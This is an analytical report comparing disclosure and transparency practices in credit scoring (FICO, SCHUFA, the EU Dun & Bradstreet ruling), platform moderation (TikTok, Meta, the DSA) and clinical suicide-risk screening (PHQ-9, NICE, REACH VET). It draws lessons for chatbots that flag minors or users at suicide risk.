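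The Los Angeles Times columnist thought some people would probably try to game their scores, for example by paying bills on time just before applying for a loan and then lapsing. If enough borrowers did this, scores would no longer predict who repays. That had not happened by 2007, seven years after Fair Isaac published its factors. Fortney quotes a Federal Reserve report to Congress from that year, which found that borrowers with higher scores defaulted less often throughout the range and that scores were predictive for all major demographic groups. The report did not compare scores from before and after disclosure, so disclosure could still have made them slightly less accurate.

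*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) gives more direct evidence of what borrowers do with the information. It reports a field experiment with the lender Sallie Mae and more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive regular emails saying they could view their FICO score. The emails reduced the share of borrowers who fell behind on payments by less than one percentage point and raised the average score by less than one point. In a survey, borrowers who were sent the emails were also less likely to overestimate their scores. The effects are tiny, but many people never opened the score, and an email costs almost nothing. Lenders also want borrowers to pay on time, so this counts as improvement rather than gaming.

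"Piggybacking" is closer to what Fair Isaac's defenders feared. A cardholder can add someone else as an authorised user, and the account's history may then appear in that person's credit record. Parents do this for their children. Credit-repair firms turned it into a business by paying people with old, well-kept accounts to add strangers, who never used the card. This raised the strangers' scores without making them more reliable borrowers. Brevoort, Avery and Canner (2013), in *Credit Where None Is Due?*, used real credit records to simulate adding such an account, and found the largest score gains among people with short or thin histories.

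Fair Isaac announced in 2007 that its next model would ignore authorised-user accounts. That would have hurt spouses and children who had benefited honestly, and in 2008 the company said it had found a way to keep these accounts in the model while limiting the benefit to strangers. So some people did game a factor that was easy to fake, and Fair Isaac responded by changing how it treated that factor rather than by hiding scores again.

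### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The firm told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that the rest was a trade secret.

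An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed much more: her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert thought the firm should also list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

The Court of Justice instead held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, so that she can understand which data it used and contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result could be enough. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal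 commentary, considers this a good method. In a case like hers, the firm might explain that two more years at the same address would have secured the contract.

The ruling also limits the use of trade secrecy to refuse access. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would compromise a business secret, but the court held that a country may not decide such cases in advance. A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a secret or another person's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. It may allow access to only part of the material, but the person should not be left with nothing.

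Dun & Bradstreet gave CK information suggesting that her credit was very good, but the profile behind the refusal indicated that she could not afford €10 a month. The court held that the firm has to explain how it arrived at the profile it actually used. AI companies could have the same problem, since some have published classifiers for research that may differ from their live systems.

This right applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) notes that the court read "decision" broadly in an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, counting a score as a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, automatically placing child restrictions on an adult's account might qualify if the effects were serious enough. An alert to a parent probably would not if a human reviewer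 had genuinely judged the conversation first.

### SCHUFA's published score

SCHUFA has since gone further than the court required. In March 2026 it introduced a score that uses 12 criteria instead of about 100. According to PwC Legal, one aim is that consumers can in principle reproduce their own score. It also counts all credit enquiries within 28 days as one, because the old method penalised people for comparing offers. SCHUFA calls the new score the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks.

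Publishing the criteria hasn't ensured that people understand their scores. *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a survey from the month of the launch that found most Germans had never looked up their score and barely understood the logic behind it. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected accounts from people whose rating had fallen from very good or excellent to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient" with no change in their finances. These complaints don't show how common the problem is, but they point to a difficulty with any switch from secret to public criteria. People can calculate their new score, but they have no way to work out why it differs from the old one.

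Many lenders were also still using other scores. SCHUFA reports in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?* that around 25% of companies had switched from its older industry scores, and it expects about half of all customers to use the new one by the end of 2026. In September, Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) described an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that found further models in use, including a separate mortgage score. SCHUFA rejected the charge that it was less open than it claimed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). A German applicant could therefore calculate a good public score and still be refused because of another one, much as CK was.

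The law is still changing. ntv's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026) reported in October that Germany's Federal Court of Justice was examining how fully SCHUFA had to explain its calculations. Schaaf's *Schufa* (2026) reports that since 20 November the bureau has had to disclose what influences a person's score most. It is too early to know whether borrowers will game the 12 criteria, since they have had less than a year to default on loans granted under the new score.

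### Notices for two users flagged by mistake

Suppose a chatbot mistakes a 34-year-old teacher for a minor and restricts her account. For simplicity, suppose the system awards points for signs of adulthood and requires 60. All the numbers are invented.

| Factor | Average for users who just passed | Teacher | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of conversation | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Times of day | 15 | 9 | 6 |
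| Stated age | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Age of account | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 41 | |

The CFPB commentary accepts a simple way to choose reasons: find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the pass mark. Here those are topics and times of day. A notice in the American style could read:

> We have applied under-18 settings to your account because we estimate that you are under 18. The main reasons were the topics you discuss and the times of day you use the service. If this is wrong, you can confirm your age.

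The teacher can guess that the cause was the pupils' homework she pasted in. A 15-year-old who gets the same notice learns which factors matter but not how to change them, though they could probably guess too. An explanation in the style of the EU ruling is riskier. A teenager told "With less schoolwork in your chats, we would have treated you as an adult" would know how to evade the classifier. "With a confirmed date of birth, we would have treated you as an adult" is equally true and much harder to exploit. The company can therefore choose an explanation that helps the teacher more than the teenager, but the teacher would learn less about what went wrong. A real classifier has no table of points, so the company would also have to estimate which factors mattered, as lenders with complex models do.

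The second user is a novelist who drafts a character's suicide note. A reviewer takes it for the novelist's own and messages the friend named as a trusted contact. A notice might read:

> A reviewer read your conversation because a message on 4 May appeared to describe a plan for suicide. The reviewer then notified your trusted contact. If the message was fiction or about someone else, you can ask for a second review. We will correct any note we have kept about it.

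The promise to correct the note matters because stored notes, such as OpenAI's safety summaries, are the closest thing a chatbot has to a credit file. The teacher can settle her case with a document, but the novelist can only offer an explanation that someone who really was planning suicide might also give. A second reviewer would have to look for other evidence, such as earlier chapters of the novel.

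### How a chatbot flag differs from a loan refusal

Loan applicants know when a lender has refused them, but a chatbot user may never notice that the system has moved a conversation to another model or become more cautious, and so would have no reason to ask why. Lending had a milder version of this problem when borrowers unknowingly paid more, and the notices introduced in 2011 were the remedy. Sending a notice for every flag would be clumsy, because the invented system from the first section, with 99% specificity, would send most of its notices to people who were not at risk. It makes more sense to reserve individual notices for consequences such as human review, an alert or a lasting restriction.

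A notice can also do harm. Learning that a company considers you suicidal could be frightening or humiliating, and a parent or partner might see the notice first. For someone with a paranoid delusion that strangers are reading their messages, the notice would confirm in writing that a stranger had. Careful wording helps, as in the novelist's notice, which describes a message without diagnosing its author. Timing is harder, because a lender can take up to 30 days, but a warning that a friend is about to be contacted has to reach the user while they may still be in crisis.

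The signals also differ in how easily people can change them. At the U.S. House of Representatives hearing, Stuart Pratt of the credit bureaus' trade association accepted that consumers could see their scores if the scores came with a proper explanation, but he warned against revealing the triggers that services use to catch fraudulent cheques. A good payment record takes months to build, while a fraudster who knows a trigger may simply avoid it. A suicidal user can rephrase a sentence in seconds, so the wording that triggers a flag is more like a fraud trigger than a payment history, even though the user is not a criminal.

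Finally, only people the system flagged would receive a notice, so the testers who wrote openly about suicide without triggering an alert would have had nothing to contest. A chatbot company may never learn about a user it missed, whereas a lender that wrongly approves someone eventually finds out because the loan goes unpaid.

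## Content moderation: published rules and transparency reports

Social media companies have moved towards a more public kind of disclosure than a lender's refusal notice, which reaches only the person turned down. Anyone can read the companies' rules, and periodic reports count how often each company applies them and how often it reverses its decisions. People can then object to a rule that has never affected them. However, TikTok and Facebook both kept their working rules secret until someone leaked them.

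### Rules that came out by leak

The TikTok case is the closest precedent for chatbots because the rule was about vulnerable users. Köver and Reuter, of the German news site Netzpolitik, obtained the company's moderation guidelines and described them in *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*. One section covered people "susceptible to harassment or cyberbullying based on their physical or mental condition", and gave facial disfigurement, autism and Down syndrome as examples. Moderators had about half a minute to decide whether someone in a video, sometimes only 15 seconds long, had such a condition.

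If they decided that someone did, they marked the video "Risk 4", which made it visible only in the country where the user had uploaded it. A video uploaded in Germany could then reach at most 5.5 million people instead of about a billion. TikTok had a second tag, "Auto R", for users it considered particularly vulnerable. This tag kept a video out of the main For You feed once it passed a certain number of views.

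TikTok also kept a list of 24 "special users" whose videos got the second tag automatically. Some had written "Autist" in their profiles or used the hashtag #disability. Others were fat, and many displayed a rainbow flag or described themselves as lesbian, gay or non-binary. Annika, a 21-year-old kindergarten worker who posts dance videos, learned from the reporters that she was on the list. Strangers had abused her after two of her videos went viral, and one had told her to kill herself. She said she didn't care, and that her new followers had made her stronger.

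TikTok had flagged Annika correctly by its own definition, since she was a likely target for bullies. The mistake was the consequence, which reduced her audience and did nothing to the bullies. TikTok could have reported excellent precision for this rule, and nobody would have spotted the problem. Critics such as Constantin Grosch of the disability group AbilityWatch, who argued that measures should restrict the bullying and not its victims, needed to know what the rule did to the people it flagged.

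It is less clear whether the leak changed the rule. The guidelines were in force until at least September 2019, but TikTok told Netzpolitik that it had already replaced them and had never intended them as a long-term solution. The leak did lead to a public admission from TikTok, reported by the British news site Gazette, that the approach was "wrong". Moderation staff had repeatedly raised the same objections internally, but managers in China had dismissed them. Annika also learned from the leak why her videos might have been reaching fewer people.

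In 2017, The Guardian published leaked documents believed to be Facebook's internal rules. The Columbia Journalism Review article *Facebook pulls back the curtain on what kinds of speech it tolerates* (2018) describes the controversy over guidelines under which moderators were supposed to leave up threats of violence against women, children and ethnic groups if the threats weren't too specific.

In April 2018 Facebook published its enforcement guidelines itself and expanded appeals. The guidelines ran to 27 pages and defined more than 20 offences, according to Bateyko (2018) in *Week in Review*. Bickert (2018), who ran Facebook's global policy management, wrote that the two changes together would "create a clear path for us to improve over time", and announced public forums in Germany, India, the United States and elsewhere. Bateyko connects the release with the Cambridge Analytica data scandal,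 so the leak was probably not the only cause.

### From voluntary principles to the Digital Services Act

A month later a coalition of advocacy groups and academics drew up the Santa Clara Principles, a set of minimum standards for platforms. As Benton Institute's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation* summarises them, a platform should publish the number of posts it removes and accounts it suspends, tell users what it prohibits and why it acted against them, and let them appeal. The principles are voluntary, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has since turned similar demands into law. The text adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU (2022) sets out the main duties in this order:

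- Article 14 requires a platform's terms to describe any restrictions it imposes on what users post. The description has to cover its moderation policies and tools, including algorithmic decisions and human review, in plain language.
- Article 15 requires a report at least once a year. It must count the platform's own moderation decisions by type of violation, detection method and restriction, and give the number of complaints and reversals. For automated tools it must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error".
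- Article 17 requires a statement of reasons for a user whose post the platform removes or demotes, or whose account it suspends, because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, any use of automation, and the ways to contest it.

Users then have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't decide the complaint by software alone. Users can also go to a certified outside body, whose ruling is not binding.

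TikTok could have argued that Article 17 didn't require it to give Annika reasons for applying its old rule to her videos. The article covers only actions a platform takes because content is illegal or breaks its terms, and her videos did neither. Article 14 would have been more useful to her, because it covers any restriction on what users post. Article 17 would also be hard to apply to a chatbot flag. Even if a court treated the chatbot as a hosting service under the act, a company that flags a user as possibly suicidal isn't accusing them of breaking the rules.

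### Reading the figures from TikTok and Facebook

Platforms at first reported in whatever format they liked. European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced the first round in a common, machine-readable template. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared those reports, which cover July to December 2025, with a public EU database in which platforms file every statement of reasons. The database holds details of each decision but no names or posts. These are the figures for two of the eight platforms they studied:

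| July to December 2025, EU | TikTok | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Own-initiative actions for breaking the terms, in the report | 258.7 million | 171.8 million |
| The same actions in the database | 169.2 million | 183.9 million |
| Fully automated decisions in the database | 91% | None |
| Stated precision of automated moderation | 97.6% | 96% |
| Stated recall of automated moderation | 93.8% | 52% |
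| Stated accuracy of automated moderation | 91.8% | 100% |

The totals in the first two rows should match, but TikTok's differ widely. Facebook's are closer, but its report describes extensive automated moderation, while its database entries include no fully automated decisions.

The stated error rates combine every kind of violation, so they don't show how well either platform recognises suicide and self-harm content. TikTok removed the most content for regulated goods and for sensitive or mature themes, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. If self-harm posts made up 1% of automated decisions and only 60% of those decisions were right, TikTok's overall precision would be lower by less than half a percentage point. Posts about self-harm may well be harder to judge than adverts for cigarettes, since a person describing recovery can use the same words as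 a person in danger.

TikTok gives its recall as 93.8%, the same figure that Mobile Marketing Reads reports for the share of violating content automated systems dealt with before any human review. TikTok seems to have measured what share of the violations it acted on had been caught by software. If so, a video that both the software and the moderators overlooked would not count as a miss. Facebook's 52% is much lower but may come from a stricter test.

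If the stated rates apply to the 112 million items that TikTok removed in the EU in those six months, its software wrongly removed about 2.5 million of them.

Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide from October to December 2025, 87% of them through automation, and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%. That is twice the 2.4% error rate implied by TikTok's precision figure for Europe, even though many people never complain when TikTok wrongly removes their videos. The two rates cover different places, periods and kinds of content, so they don't contradict each other, but neither is safe to quote as TikTok's error rate.

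Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* examines a similar case at Meta. In late 2024, the company's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta had probably started removing more posts that broke no rules. Outsiders could not work out how many, because some people are much more likely to appeal than others.

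Davy, a former data scientist in content moderation, argues that counts of removals and appeals cannot show whether moderation decisions follow the published rules, and that someone has to check a sample of decisions against those rules. In 2019, independent experts asked Facebook to publish precision and recall. Facebook gave a non-committal answer, even though it already used such measures internally. The new European reports provide some of this information, but only for automated moderation.

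Accuracy, the only measure the act names, is the least informative of the three. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) had warned that accuracy, taken literally as the share of correct decisions, is unsuitable when violations are rare. YouTube's report supports this, with an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15% for users' content. If both figures come from the same sample, about 1.1% of that content broke the rules, and a program that never flagged anything would also have scored 98.9%. The effect is stronger for suicide risk, where a chatbot that flags nobody would be 99.85% accurate if 0.15% of users are at risk.

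Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long seen transparency reports as public relations, and considers the act's requirement for independent audits one of its most significant innovations. The database already provides a partial check on the reports. Trujillo and colleagues found, without YouTube's help, that YouTube had reported 30 million actions it took on its own initiative on users' content, while the database held about 170,000.

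### Meta's list of dangerous organisations

The rules Facebook published in 2018 left out some that its moderators were using. In October 2020 a user posted a quotation wrongly attributed to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels to criticise Donald Trump's presidency. Facebook removed the post under its policy on dangerous individuals and organisations, which prohibits praise or support for anyone on an internal list. Moderators treated any quotation from a listed person as support unless the user added context to show otherwise. The public rules didn't explain this, and the list was secret.

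The case went to the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its moderation decisions. In *Nazi quote* (2021), the Board ordered Facebook to restore the post because people can't adjust their behaviour to rules they can't read. It recommended that Facebook define terms such as "praise" and "support", and publish the list or at least examples from it.

Meta's *Case on a Nazi quote* gives two reasons for caution: bad actors might use the information to get around enforcement, and publishing the list might endanger employees. Meta promised definitions within a few months and said it would look into publishing the list. The Board repeated its request that year in a decision about the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan. Its tracking table now records the definitions as implemented and the list as "declined after feasibility assessment".

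In October 2021 The Intercept published a copy of the list anyway, in *Revealed*. It had more than 4,000 entries, including Islamic State commanders, an Iranian tractor manufacturer, over 200 musical acts and a dead 14-year-old child soldier from Kashmir. Nearly 1,000 entries came from a US Treasury sanctions list.

Outsiders could now test Facebook's claims about the list, which it defended partly as a legal obligation. Just Security's *So, What Does Facebook Take Down?* pointed out that hundreds of the names were under no US designation or sanction, and that no US law required Facebook to remove them from the platform. The list still included several groups linked to Yemen's Houthis, months after the US government had withdrawn its terrorist designation of the movement.

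Experts consulted by The Intercept objected that Facebook had put mostly white American militias in the most lenient tier, while Middle Eastern and South Asian groups dominated the strictest one. Facebook denied favouritism, saying it sorted groups by behaviour and had more than 250 white supremacist groups in its highest tiers. Readers could check both claims against the names on the list.

Meta still didn't publish the list. Fox Business' *Leaked Facebook document reveals blacklist of dangerous organizations, individuals* reported that Meta's policy director confirmed the leak but called the leaked version "not comprehensive". A Meta official gave Canadian MPs the same two reasons for secrecy, according to the parliamentary record on openparliament.ca. When the Board later asked for aggregate information about the list, Meta objected that people could misinterpret the figures without seeing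 the list. The digital rights group SMEX pointed out that people couldn't see the list because Meta refused to publish it.

The fear for employees is hard to assess because Facebook gave The Intercept no details of any specific threat. A group that still has its accounts could plausibly evade removal by changing its name when it learns that it is listed. A group that Facebook has already removed would learn much less from the list. Meta could compare how often listed groups came back before and after October 2021, but outsiders lack the data.

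The Oversight Board's recommendations to Meta are not binding, and European law has sometimes been more effective at getting Meta to publish data. In its update for the second half of 2025, Meta marked several of the Board's requests for figures as complete, partly because its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act now include those figures.

### A report on flagged chatbot users

The Oversight Board could question Facebook's judgment because it could read the post and the comments from friends who had understood what the user meant. A chatbot conversation has no such audience, so the user may be the only person outside the company who could notice a wrong flag. To make up for that, a transparency report would have to include figures that outsiders can't collect themselves.

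Appeals would be less useful than they are on social media, where a platform can restore a removed post, because a chatbot company can't take back a message it has sent to a user's mother. The people who appeal would also be an unrepresentative sample. Someone in a crisis is unlikely to fill in a complaint form, and someone flagged correctly may insist that they were only writing fiction.

Correctness also means something different for these flags than for content moderation. A moderator can decide whether a post breaks a rule by comparing the two, but a clinician reading a transcript has to judge whether the writer is suicidal, and the transcript may not contain enough information to tell. The report should therefore show how often clinicians disagree.

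The draft below covers suicide risk for one week. It uses the invented two-stage system from the first section, with 1.2 million people at risk among 800 million users. The figures for reviews, alerts and complaints are also invented. A company would need a separate column for each category it flags, such as delusion, dependence and being under 18.

| Line of the report | Example | Where the figure comes from |
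|---|---|---|
| Active users | 800 million | Company logs |
| Users flagged by the first classifier | 9.07 million | Company logs |
| Users still flagged after the second check | 1.37 million | Company logs |
| Users whose conversations a person read | 60,000 | Company logs |
| Alerts to a parent or contact | 9,000 | Company logs |
| Users told about a review or an alert | 60,000 | Company logs |
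| Precision after the second check | 71% | Clinicians judge a random sample of flagged users |
| Precision of alerts | 90% | Clinicians judge a random sample of alerts |
| At-risk users missed | About 230,000 | Clinicians judge a random sample of unflagged users |
| Agreement between clinicians | 75% | Two clinicians judge the same conversations separately |
| Decisions contested, and reversed | 1,500 and 600 | Complaint records |
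| Changes to definitions or thresholds | One, with its date | Change log |

The figures in a transparency report should track the same group of users from the first flag to the last consequence. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, found that platforms' reports often gave unconnected figures for removals, complaints and automatic deletions. Linked figures wouldn't reveal which signals trigger a flag, so they wouldn't help users avoid one.

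The number of people missed is the most valuable line and the hardest to fill in. In this example, only about one unflagged user in 3,500 is at risk, so clinicians who read the conversations of 100,000 unflagged users should find around 29 such people. With so few cases, the estimate of the total missed could range from about 155,000 to 330,000 by chance alone. Because at-risk users are so rare, the audit would also produce many false positives, as the flagging system does. If the clinicians wrongly judged just one healthy user in a thousand to be at risk, they would add about 100 false cases to the 29 real ones, and the estimate would rise above a million.

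A company could reduce the problem by drawing more of the sample from conversations that scored just below the threshold, weighting the results to correct for this, and having a second clinician confirm every case. It would still have to let strangers read the private conversations of thousands of people it had no reason to worry about. Moderators who check a sample of public posts intrude much less.

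Companies could also file a short record of each flag, as in the EU database, with its category and consequence but none of the conversation. Researchers could then compare the records with the published totals, as Trujillo and colleagues did. The records would have to be vague about dates and places, because if only one teenager in a small town triggered an alert that week, a classmate might work out who it was.

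## Clinical guidelines and screening tools: criteria published with their evidence

Doctors often decide who is vulnerable using criteria that are publicly available along with the research behind them. A psychiatrist who disagrees with a rule can therefore challenge the studies as well as the wording. Researchers have criticised the evidence for suicide risk scales so thoroughly that the official guidance for clinicians in England is now not to use them for prediction.

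### What a trustworthy guideline includes

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for treating or assessing a group of patients. HMP Global Learning Network's *IOM standards and clinical practice guidelines* lists complaints that critics had made about guidelines by 2011: weak evidence, a tendency to promote more care instead of more effective care, and secrecy about how panels reached their conclusions. In response, the Institute of Medicine, an influential American advisory body since renamed the National Academy of Medicine, set out eight standards in *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011).

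| Standard | What the developers do | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain the process and who paid for it | Hidden influence by a sponsor |
| Conflicts of interest | Declare and limit them | Panel members who profit from their own advice |
| Balanced panel | Include several professions and patients | The habits of one profession |
| Systematic review | Search for all relevant studies by a stated method | Picking the favourable ones |
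| Graded evidence | Rate the evidence and the strength of each recommendation | A guess that looks as solid as a finding |
| Clear wording | State exactly what to do and when | Clinicians applying one rule in different ways |
| External review | Invite comments from outsiders | Mistakes the whole panel shares |
| Updating | Date the guideline and revise it | Advice that newer studies have overturned |

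AGREE II is a checklist for assessing guidelines, developed by an international group of researchers. Assessors score 23 items from 1 to 7, including whether the guideline's developers linked each recommendation to evidence and kept the funder's views out of the content. A high score shows that the developers worked carefully and explained their reasoning, though they may still have reached the wrong conclusion.

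### Suicide questions that anyone can read

The PHQ-9 is a one-page depression questionnaire that doctors worldwide use. Patients rate how often nine problems have bothered them in the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". A total of 10 is the usual threshold for possible major depression, and in 2001 the questionnaire's developers reported 88% sensitivity and 88% specificity at that score. The questions, scoring, threshold and error rates are public.

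The ninth question asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. Any answer above "not at all" normally calls for a follow-up, even if the total score is low, because the question combines a passive wish to be dead with self-harm and the clinician can't tell from the answer which one the patient means.

The follow-up is often the Columbia scale, whose short version has up to six questions. Hospitals choose their own responses, but a common arrangement looks like this:

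| Question | Subject | Typical step after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wishing to be dead | Refer to mental health care |
| 2 | Thoughts of killing oneself | Refer, and ask questions 3 to 5 |
| 3 | Thinking about how | Assess the same day and consider precautions |
| 4 | Some intention of acting | Assess immediately and don't leave the patient alone |
| 5 | A plan, with the intention of carrying it out | As for question 4 |
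| 6 | An attempt or preparations | As for question 4 if in the past three months, otherwise as for question 3 |

A patient who answers "no" to the second question goes straight to the sixth. A nurse who heard the Youth AI Safety Institute tester's remark about making "a plan to end it" could ask the second question to clear up the ambiguity. A chatbot could ask it too, and would then rely less on hidden signals to infer the answer.

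Direct questions miss many people, however. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that 72% of suicides in one analysis were among patients whose answer to the ninth question had been negative. Some patients deny suicidal thoughts they are having, and others develop them later. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* describes data in which the 6% of patients who reported such thoughts on more than half the days accounted for 35% of suicide attempts and deaths. Their rate was about eight times everyone else's, so the question is informative, but the other 94% still accounted for most of the attempts and deaths.

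### Why England advises against risk scales

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes guidelines for the health service in England. NICE's *Self-harm* (2022) tells clinicians not to use risk scales, or an overall rating of low, medium or high, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. The guideline says mental health professionals should instead assess what the person needs and work out with them what lies behind the self-harm and what could make it better or worse. Clinicians in England can still ask the Columbia questions to start that conversation, but sorting patients by their answers, as in the table above, comes close to what NICE rejects.

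Researchers could test the scales and find them weak because the questions and cut-offs were available to them. They gave the same scales to patients in several hospitals and recorded who later harmed themselves again. Most scales predicted this no better than clinicians' or patients' own estimates, and some did considerably worse, according to the University of Manchester's summary, *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used*.

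People sometimes overstate the case against suicide risk scales. A *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) puts their precision below 5% and concludes that "they are wrong over 95% of the time", but that is true only of the patients they rate as high risk. Healthcare Conferences UK's *NHS England Releases New Guidance* reports that four in five of the people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services had been rated "low" or "no" risk. This could be true even of a fairly informative scale if nearly all patients get those ratings. But a service that reserved its help for high-risk patients would not have helped most of the people who died.

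NICE also published *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022), which lists the recommendations it supports. In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel object that the review's limitations left NICE with very little evidence, yet it drew firm conclusions. They could make that argument only because they could compare the strength of the advice with the studies behind it.

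Three years later, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies of newer algorithms, covering 35 million records, and found them no better than the old scales. In ordinary patient groups, the algorithms missed more than half of the people who later died by suicide or went to hospital for self-harm. Precision was about 6% for suicide and 16% to 17% for self-harm. One of the team, Greg Carter, was also the first author of an Australian and New Zealand guideline that had already advised against sorting patients by risk. Readers may want to take this overlap into account, and they can do so because his name is on both documents.

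As in the first section's invented examples, precision is low mainly because the outcome is rare. A flag multiplies the odds of the outcome by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). The pooled ratios in the review ran from 6.5 to 9.9. Suppose a slightly better algorithm has a ratio of 10 in each of three cases. In the general population, about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year, and a flag raises that risk to about one in 1,000. Among people who have just left hospital after self-harm, 2% die by suicide within a year, and a flag raises that to 17%. For repeated self-harm in the same group, a flag raises the risk from 16% to 66%.

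The design of some studies obscures this effect. Edgcomb's 2023 study of children in American emergency departments, one of the 53, had a precision of 90%, but 47% of the children in its sample had harmed themselves. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where 0.7% of patients harm themselves, precision would be about 7%. Readers can calculate this if a study reports enough numbers. Spittal and colleagues had to leave out 48 other studies that did not.

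Chatbot companies can't apply these figures directly to their own systems. Most of the algorithms in the review used medical records to predict who might harm themselves weeks or months later, whereas a chatbot may be reading a message about what someone intends to do tonight. Responding to a clear statement of intent is not the kind of prediction NICE warns against. Applying the "credible and imminent threat" threshold in California's Adam's Law is closer to that kind of prediction, because the company must judge what someone is about to do.

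The research is more directly relevant to users a system does not flag. Spittal and colleagues recommend assessing and helping every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm, whatever their score. For a chatbot, this would mean making helplines easy for everyone to find and never treating the lack of a flag as evidence that a user is safe.

### REACH VET and its critics

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) program REACH VET is the closest thing to a public test of an automated suicide flag. Since early 2017 it has scored patients' medical records every month and flagged the 0.1% of patients at highest risk at each facility, more than 6,000 people in all. A coordinator alerts a clinician, who reviews the patient's care and contacts them. In Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), the head of the VA's suicide prevention office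 says staff tell veterans about their elevated risk, offer resources and ask what would help. Hearing about the flag from a person who offers help is gentler than receiving an automated notice.

VA researchers published a first version of the suicide risk model, with 381 variables, in 2015. Kessler, Hwang and colleagues then showed in *Developing a practical suicide risk prediction model for targeting high-risk patients* (2017) that 61 variables worked about as well. These variables include recent suicide attempts, emergency visits, some medications, and diagnoses such as depression and bipolar disorder.

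In March 2024 the charity Disabled American Veterans pointed out that the model did not account for military sexual trauma (sexual assault or harassment during service). That spring, The Fuller Project's investigation *Artificial Intelligence* reported that the model also left out violence by a partner. The model gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but to no group of women. About one in three women who use the VA tell its staff that they have experienced military sexual trauma, compared with one in 50 men.

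The VA replied that it had considered sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables, and that sexual trauma was not among the strongest predictors. It had also found that divorce and bereavement predicted suicide in men but not in women. The defence is statistically reasonable, because something can raise a person's risk without improving a model that already counts the depression and emergency visits that often follow it. HealthDay's *Sexual assault triples suicide risk among veterans* (2025) reports a later study that found triple the risk in both sexes, even after accounting for post-traumatic stress disorder, but that doesn't establish how much sexual trauma would improve a model that already uses 61 other variables.

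The defence also has gaps. In *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (Nextgov/FCW, 2024), Naomi Mathis of Disabled American Veterans said that many veterans never report sexual trauma. A variable missing from many records will look like a weaker predictor than it is. About nine in ten VA patients are men, so a model trained on all patients will mostly reflect what predicts suicide in men.

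Women made up 7% of the patients in the top risk tier in the program's first two years. That doesn't prove bias, since fewer women than men die by suicide. A fairer test would compare the share of women who died after a flag with the share of men. The Fuller Project asked for data on flagged veterans, but the VA would release it only through a formal freedom of information request, so outsiders could debate the variables but not check the results.

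The VA began using a revised model, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025, according to McCarthy's slides, and officials confirmed this at a U.S. House of Representatives (2025) hearing on 15 September. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the new model includes military sexual trauma and partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity. The critics probably influenced the choice of variables, but they were not the only pressure. A senator had introduced a bill to require the change, and the old model's weights dated from 2017.

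Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* summarises a published study of version 2.0 of the model, which drew on 650 predictors and data from more than 7 million veterans. It reports that the model identified cases better, with "equitable performance across demographic groups". The data come from 2016 to 2019, so this performance still needs to be confirmed on the patients the model flags now.

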